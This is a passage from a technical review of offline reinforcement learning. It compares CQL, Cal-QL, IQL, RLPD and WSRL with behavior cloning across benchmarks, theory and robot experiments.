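| Move object, open drawer, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
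| Door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |

The drawer results are the strongest in the study. Changing the data improved results more than changing the algorithm. On the first task, tuned CQL scored 9 points higher than cloning on the same expert data, and noisy data added another 62. Kumar and colleagues point out that the gap over cloning was wider on the first task than on the third, which is half as long. But the first task is also harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

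On expert data, untuned CQL did worse than cloning in nine of the eleven tests, while tuned CQL did better in eight. Several of those eight leads are small, and the averages come from three training runs. On the pen task, the 1.1-point gap is much smaller than the variation between runs. Cloning stayed ahead on the door task and in the large maze, and no method moved the ball to its target. As the theory predicts, varied starting positions helped CQL in the medium maze, where it reached 67.0 percent, compared with 55.2 for cloning.

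Kumar and colleagues tuned offline RL without any new interaction with the environment. If the critic's values kept falling during training, they took this as a sign of overfitting. They then applied dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, and chose the first saved policy after the values peaked. If the values settled, they suspected underfitting and added a regularizer that lets the network use more of its capacity. They gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best policy from the whole of training.

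On seven Atari games, tuned CQL beat cloning on five when both trained on expert data. CQL also beat expert cloning on five when it trained on the same amount of data, half expert and half from early exploration. Pong and Q*bert were the exceptions both times. Cloning followed by one step of policy improvement still fell short of CQL. On Seaquest with the mixed data, it scored 22.5, while CQL scored 125.0.

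### Advice to practitioners

In *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) turned these findings into advice. Cloning is a good, simple choice when the goal is just to mimic expert demonstrations. If good and bad trajectories are mixed, filtering by return before cloning may be enough. They recommend offline RL when the data are noisy, the starting conditions change, a solution requires stitching together parts of different trajectories, or mistakes in most states do little harm.

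Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine also make a broader case for offline RL in fields where trial and error is dangerous, such as autonomous driving and medical treatment planning. An agent in these fields can learn from the logs of people or hand-designed controllers without exploring. It can also learn what to avoid. Even weighted cloning only trains a policy on what to do, while a critic can learn that an action leads to trouble several steps later. They cite intensive care admissions as a case where this matters.

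The argument is reasonable, but the 2022 experiments don't test it in a field like medicine or driving. They took place entirely in simulators and games, and their largest gains depended on records of failures, which hospitals and car companies try to avoid. The suggested remedies are to simulate failures, which requires a trustworthy simulator, or to run a cloned policy and keep its mistakes, which is trial and error again. Choosing a policy by the trend in its critic's values also gives little assurance before it is used on patients.

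### Does cloning really get worse with the horizon?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning's error need not grow with the horizon at all. The older analysis multiplied the chance of a mistake at each step by the number of steps and by the cost of going wrong. Theirs looks at whole trajectories. A cloned policy loses return only on trajectories where it departs from the expert somewhere, and each of those costs at most R, the largest possible total reward. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ,

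$$\text{loss} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose among.

Several assumptions carry the result. Training must maximize the log-probability of the expert's actions, and the set Π must contain the expert's policy. R must not grow with the horizon, and neither may the complexity of Π, which usually means using the same network parameters at every step. Relaxing the last two changes how the error grows:

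| | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward bounded | No growth | H |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | H | H² |

A stochastic expert adds a term to the error that shrinks only as 1/√n, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as H². If Π does not contain the expert's policy, the error may or may not depend on the horizon again, depending on how one measures the misfit. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not make cloning noticeably worse. Cloning did get worse with length on a bracket-matching task, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

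Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper arises because Kumar and colleagues count recorded steps (N), while Foster and colleagues count demonstrations (n). If a demonstration lasts about H steps, then N is about nH, and the 2022 cloning bound |S|H/N becomes |S|/n, which doesn't depend on the horizon H. The horizon also drops out of the leading term of the noisy-data RL bound. The conversion is rough, since the 2022 theory treats steps as independent samples, but it suggests that the contrast between √H and H holds for a fixed number of steps, where longer tasks mean fewer demonstrations. The 2024 result doesn't affect the case for offline RL on noisy data, because it compares cloning with methods that can query the expert during training. It also measures loss against the demonstrator, so a poor demonstrator still yields a poor clone.

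Experiments with neural networks have given less support to the claim that offline RL copes better with long tasks. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) compared CQL, cloning and the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions without Q-learning. Cloning and the Decision Transformer became preferable to CQL as the horizon grew, and were also preferable when the data came from human demonstrations. CQL did best when the environment was highly random and the data was poor.

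In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out a shortage of data by giving IQL, two other offline RL methods and cloning up to a billion steps of data on four long simulated tasks. No method solved all four, and every one failed completely at rearranging eight cubes, although data from the same scripts were enough for versions with fewer objects. They attribute this to bootstrapped critics accumulating more error on longer tasks. When they trained critics on a puzzle requiring hundreds or thousands of correct choices in a row, bootstrapping across 64 steps at a time worked better than bootstrapping across one. The 2022 bounds assume a table of counts instead of a network, which Kumar and colleagues list among the limits of their analysis.

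### Robots, 2025–2026

The advice about mixed-quality data has held up better. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained single policies on data from 16 simulated walking robots. On expert data, cloning and IQL scored almost the same for walking forward, at 63.3 and 63.4. On data collected throughout the robots' training, IQL beat cloning by 54.6 to 49.7 for walking forward and 51.9 to 42.9 for walking backward. When 70 percent of the data was poor, IQL still did better for walking forward, but cloning did better for walking backward, by 41.4 to 38.7.

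Training on all the robots together hurt some of them. With the poor forward data, IQL scored 78.9 on the two-legged Unitree G1 when trained on that robot alone and 0.9 when trained on all 16. Some four-legged robots had similarly large gains from the joint training. Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to policy updates that conflict between robots with different bodies, and they reduced the conflict by updating similar robots together.

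Coverage is the harder condition to meet in manipulation. In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) added play, failed attempts and other imperfect data to expert demonstrations. They gave expert steps a reward of 1 and all others 0, so that the robot would learn to return to states the expert had visited. Standard IDQL, which uses IQL's critic, often failed to learn this because two trajectories in a continuous space almost never pass through the same state. The critic was fairly accurate near the data, but the cloned model proposed too narrow a range of actions. Forcing that model to act similarly in similar states widened the range, and the robot succeeded from many more starting positions, both in simulation and in real furniture assembly.

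Park and Levine (2026) observe in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large robot systems still rely mainly on cloning. Their experiments also raise a concern about scripted experts, on which the 2022 drawer and maze results depend. Scripts in older benchmarks tend to produce extreme or evenly spread actions, while people move smoothly and follow plans that a single state does not reveal. When Park and Levine wrote scripts that imitate these human habits, cloned policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited data, but policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. This practice became standard in robot cloning only after 2022, so a comparison on human demonstrations today would test offline RL against a stronger form of cloning than the hand tasks did.

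## Cal-QL (2023) and the later tests of pretrained value functions

CQL, the main offline RL method in the 2022 comparison with cloning, learns well from stored data, but its performance often collapses when practice begins and recovers slowly. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) traced this drop, called unlearning, to the scale of CQL's values and corrected the scale with a one-line change to the training objective. Kumar and Levine were the senior authors.

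### How CQL lowers values

CQL trains its critic by minimizing

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim \text{data}}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\right]$$

The squared error is the ordinary Bellman loss, with the same kind of target y as in AWAC. The term multiplied by α is a penalty that lowers the values of actions the current policy proposes and raises the values of recorded actions. These two effects roughly cancel when the policy mostly proposes recorded actions. If the policy shifts toward an unseen action with an inflated value, the penalty lowers that value until the policy no longer favors the action.

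CQL's penalty depends only on differences between actions' Q-values, so subtracting 9 from every Q-value leaves it unchanged. The Bellman loss only weakly discourages such a shift. With γ = 0.99, the target falls by 8.91 when the estimate falls by 9, so the error at most steps changes by just 0.09. It changes by the full 9 only at steps that end an episode, where the target contains no estimate. CQL can therefore rank actions correctly while greatly underestimating all their values.

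### Why CQL unlearns

Nakamoto and colleagues compared AWAC, IQL, CQL and another offline method on a simulated task in which a robot arm uses camera images to pick up an object with a distracting object nearby. All four scored about 50 out of 100 after offline training. During online training, CQL first got much worse and needed many steps to recover, while the other three improved slowly. CQL's average Q-value was far below the true value when online training began, and it rose to the true range as performance recovered.

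Suppose CQL has learned to take the best action in the AWAC example. The action's true return is 4, but the critic estimates it at −5. Early in online training, the agent tries a new action and earns 0. The critic correctly learns a value near 0 for the new action, and since 0 is higher than −5, the policy switches to it. The agent then has to rediscover that its original action was better.

A lower bound on the estimates prevents this. In this example, the behavior policy's value is 2.33, the average over the three recorded actions. If the estimate for the learned policy cannot fall below 2.33, an action that returns 0 will not displace it. However, a new action that returns 3 could still look better than one that returns 4.

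### The calibrated objective

Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated with respect to a reference policy μ if, in every state in the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \ge V^{\mu}(s)$$

In other words, the estimated value of the learned policy must be at least the true value of the reference policy. Cal-QL uses the behavior policy as its reference and changes only CQL's penalty:

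$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{data},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big)$$

The penalty works as it does in CQL until the value falls below the floor, where the maximum equals the constant V^μ(s), so the penalty has no gradient and stops pushing the value down. The Bellman loss can still pull an individual estimate below the floor, but Nakamoto and colleagues found that the condition held on average across the dataset's states.

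Cal-QL estimates V^μ by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each recorded step. This return is a noisy sample of the behavior policy's value, but it involves no bootstrapping. On simulated kitchen tasks, replacing these returns with a network trained to predict them made little difference. Locomotion recordings don't end in a terminal state, so the researchers used a SARSA critic to estimate V^μ for those tasks.

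Their analysis concerns regret, the total return lost during practice compared with always following the best policy. Over K rounds, with s₀ the starting state, it splits into two sums:

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_0) - \max_a Q_k(s_0,a)\right]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_k(s_0,a) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\right]}_{\text{overestimation}}$$

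Conservatism limits overestimation, and the floor limits miscalibration to V* − V^μ per round. In the example, after CQL's policy switches, it loses 4 per round, all from miscalibration. With the floor, miscalibration is at most 1.67 per round. If the policy keeps taking the best action, the overestimation term is negative and cancels the miscalibration.

The paper proves that regret is bounded by the smaller of two quantities. The first grows as √K and is no worse than an earlier bound for online RL that uses offline data without conservatism or calibration. The second is a √K term plus K(V* − V^μ), so it helps mainly when the behavior policy is close to optimal. The proof assumes a pessimistic critic instead of deriving one from CQL's penalty. It also assumes that the floor is enforced exactly, which is not true of the practical algorithm.

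### The 11-task comparison

The main experiments used four datasets from the medium and large AntMaze tasks, three kitchen datasets, the three hand tasks from the AWAC paper and the camera-based picking task. In the kitchen tasks, a simulated arm must complete four subtasks. Regret here is averaged over the steps of practice and scaled so that 1 is the worst possible result.

| Method | Average score before practice | Average score after practice | Average regret |
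|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 16 | 20 | 0.82 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on 9 of the 11 tasks and the lowest regret on 8. Its offline policies were no better than those of IQL or CQL, so its lead came from fine-tuning. AWAC's average was low largely because it scored 0 on all four mazes. On the pen task, AWAC and IQL both rose from 88 to 92.

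Two simpler remedies did not work. Pretraining with CQL and then switching to SAC, which lacks CQL's penalty, lowered the average score from 42 to 29. Giving IQL five times as many updates per online step on the picking task did not raise its final performance, and more aggressive policy updates often caused unlearning.

Calibration mattered most where the data were narrow. On the pen task, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. In the medium mazes, where the data are broad, both finished at 97 or 98. To test whether narrow data explained the difference, Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a narrow dataset in a medium maze, using a scripted controller with one fixed start and one fixed goal. CQL's performance dropped when online training began and never recovered, whereas Cal-QL showed no unlearning. With the standard, diverse data for a medium maze, the value estimates were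 almost always above the floor already, and the two methods behaved alike.

The change can also slightly worsen results. Over 15 locomotion datasets, Cal-QL finished with an average score of 90 and regret of 0.17, compared with 96 and 0.12 for CQL.

### Conflicting scores for CQL

On the diverse dataset for the large maze, CQL scores 87 after fine-tuning in the Cal-QL paper and 0 in the IQL paper. The IQL paper partly explains the gap. Its team ran CQL's original code and got offline results below the published ones, especially in the medium and large mazes. Consulting the CQL team and trying another implementation did not help.

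Nakamoto and colleagues built on different code. Their Bellman targets used the highest value among ten sampled next actions, and in the mazes they set a threshold for the penalty instead of a fixed α. Neither paper shows which difference caused the gap.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) ran an independent benchmark in *CORL*, a library of reimplemented algorithms that they later extended to Cal-QL. On the disputed dataset, their CQL rose from 35.5 to 91.75 and their Cal-QL from 44 to 91.5. CQL's earlier score of 0 therefore probably reflects a problem with those runs, not a limit of the algorithm. Across all six mazes, CQL finished at 95.6 with regret of 0.11, and Cal-QL at 97.3 with regret of 0.07. Tarasov and colleagues concluded that the two did not differ greatly.

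That agrees with the finding that calibration hardly matters on broad data. On the harder hand manipulation tasks, both methods scored about 0 before and after online training, while IQL rose from 21.7 to 45.0. Tarasov and colleagues used D4RL's original data, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues had used a modified version that cut each trajectory off at its first success, so this was not a direct replication.

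CQL's sensitivity to settings may also have contributed. In CORL, its critic needed five hidden layers for the mazes, but that depth hurt performance on other tasks. The benchmark results therefore confirm that CQL can fine-tune well in mazes, but not that Cal-QL makes large gains on hand-manipulation tasks with narrow data.

### Is offline value training worth its cost?

Cal-QL improves a pretrained critic, while RLPD, the version of SAC by Ball and colleagues, skips pretraining and mixes the offline data into online training. Its layer normalization limits the size of the features that enter the critic's last layer, so the size of that layer's weights bounds every Q-value. This prevents unseen actions from receiving arbitrarily high values without preventing the policy from trying them.

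RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 tasks, including fine-tuned IQL on the mazes and hand tasks. It solved all six mazes within 300,000 online steps, less than a third of the steps allotted to earlier methods. It still beat IQL on the hand tasks when Ball and colleagues gave it only 22 expert demonstrations per task, but it made no progress on these tasks without layer normalization. However, RLPD starts online training with an untrained policy, which can be slow or dangerous on a real machine.

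Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with RLPD at 20 updates per online step, after adding RLPD's normalization and ensembles to Cal-QL's critic. Over three training runs, Cal-QL generally reached a similar or higher final score with less regret. But in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that RLPD outperformed Cal-QL in three environments. Kumar and Levine co-wrote both papers.

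The settings differed. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used four updates per step and ten Q-networks. They also emphasized learning speed and final performance, whereas regret includes the early steps, when RLPD's policy is still poor. Neither team compared the two methods at both update rates, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

### Discarding the old data

Zhou and colleagues mainly asked whether an agent could fine-tune without the old data, since continuing to train on a large dataset takes a lot of computation. Existing methods could not do this. On a kitchen task, IQL and CQL fell to almost 0 percent success and never recovered. Cal-QL also dropped, then recovered, but struggled to improve beyond its pretrained level. Zhou and colleagues call the near-permanent loss "forgetting" to distinguish it from "unlearning".

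They attribute the failure to a "downward spiral" in the critic:

1. The agent starts practicing and reaches states and actions that the offline data did not contain.
2. The Bellman targets for these steps use the pretrained critic's estimates, which conservative training has made very low outside the data.
3. The low targets pull down the values of the new steps, and those values enter the targets for other steps.
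4. If training continues with CQL or Cal-QL, the penalty lowers the values of untried actions still further.

By the time the values recover, the policy has lost its pretrained behavior. Keeping the offline data slows this process because part of each batch still consists of familiar steps. Cal-QL's floor helps less here because offline training applies it only in states from the dataset. This explanation fits CQL and Cal-QL better than IQL, whose values also fell even though it does not penalize unseen actions.

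Zhou and colleagues' remedy is Warm Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL). The agent first runs its pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without changing it and stores the results. It then trains on these and later steps with SAC, using ten Q-networks, layer normalization and four updates per step. The warmup gives the critic data from the policy's own experience before the policy starts to change. Performance still dips at first but recovers quickly.

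WSRL learned at least as fast as methods that kept the offline data. The warmup also worked better than keeping 5,000 steps of that data. Fine-tuning with Cal-QL after the same warmup was much slower than with SAC. Switching from CQL to SAC had worked poorly in the Cal-QL paper, but WSRL changed several things at once, including the ensemble, the normalization and the number of updates.

A real robot arm then had to fit a plastic block's pegs into matching holes. The researchers pretrained it with Cal-QL on about 17,000 steps from an earlier training run, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of practice with WSRL, including 11 of warmup, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a robot learning system built on RLPD, had the same data but no pretraining, and it failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes of practice. This is good evidence that pretraining helps on this task, but WSRL started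 with both the pretrained policy and the pretrained critic, so the result doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

### Pretraining the policy but not the critic

Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, isolated the Q-function's contribution. For each of six simulated manipulation tasks, they trained a policy by imitation on 10 to 100 demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with either a pretrained or a randomly initialized Q-function. Pretraining the Q-function helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Early advantages faded as fine-tuning continued. RLPD and a second algorithm, both at 20 updates per step, gave similar results.

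Dong and colleagues argue that offline training estimates the values of the original policy, while fine-tuning needs those of a better one. To test this, they trained a policy that succeeded almost every time, then checked how often its critic preferred the actions of a fully trained RL agent. Its preferences were close to those of critics from successful online training, but not the same. Three ways of improving the policy's values offline did not eliminate the difference.

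Narrow data are another problem. If a policy always acts in nearly the same way, its critic learns how good each state is but little about which action to choose. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same demonstrations and filled the buffer with attempts from all of them. This improved fine-tuning performance by an average of 26 percent over ordinary Q-function pretraining, but it required collecting the extra attempts.

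Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, also discard the offline critic. They pretrain a policy by behavior cloning, then briefly train a new critic on the offline data, using 10,000 warmup updates that take about 30 seconds. With FQL as the base algorithm, their method reached a final success rate of about 70 percent on a button puzzle, compared with less than 40 percent for conventional pretraining. It also did clearly better on a three-cube task, but results were mostly about equal on tasks with human demonstrations.

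Most of these comparisons change the policy as well as the critic, because conventional pretraining uses the critic to shape the policy. The exception is the QC algorithm, which trains its policy by behavioral cloning in either case and uses the critic only to choose among the actions the policy proposes. With QC, a new critic moderately improved results on the puzzle and the three-cube task and made little difference elsewhere. This is the study's clearest evidence that an offline critic can hold back fine-tuning, and it suggests a smaller effect than the FQL result does.

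In WSRL's own tests, a pretrained Q-function also brought no additional benefit on the kitchen and hand tasks, but it sped up learning in the mazes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the speedup to the mazes' broader data. Dong and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation, because they used small sets of demonstrations. Li and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with it, because a new critic did as well or better on the puzzle and cube tasks even with datasets of one million to 100 million steps.

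A likely reason is that both 2026 studies kept the old data during practice, so a new critic could quickly learn from the data. WSRL discards the data, so only the pretrained networks retain information from them. None of the three studies varies both the coverage of the old data and access to them on the same tasks. For now, long offline critic training is hard to justify when the data remain available and a short warmup can replace it. It is easiest to justify when the data are broad and the agent cannot keep them.
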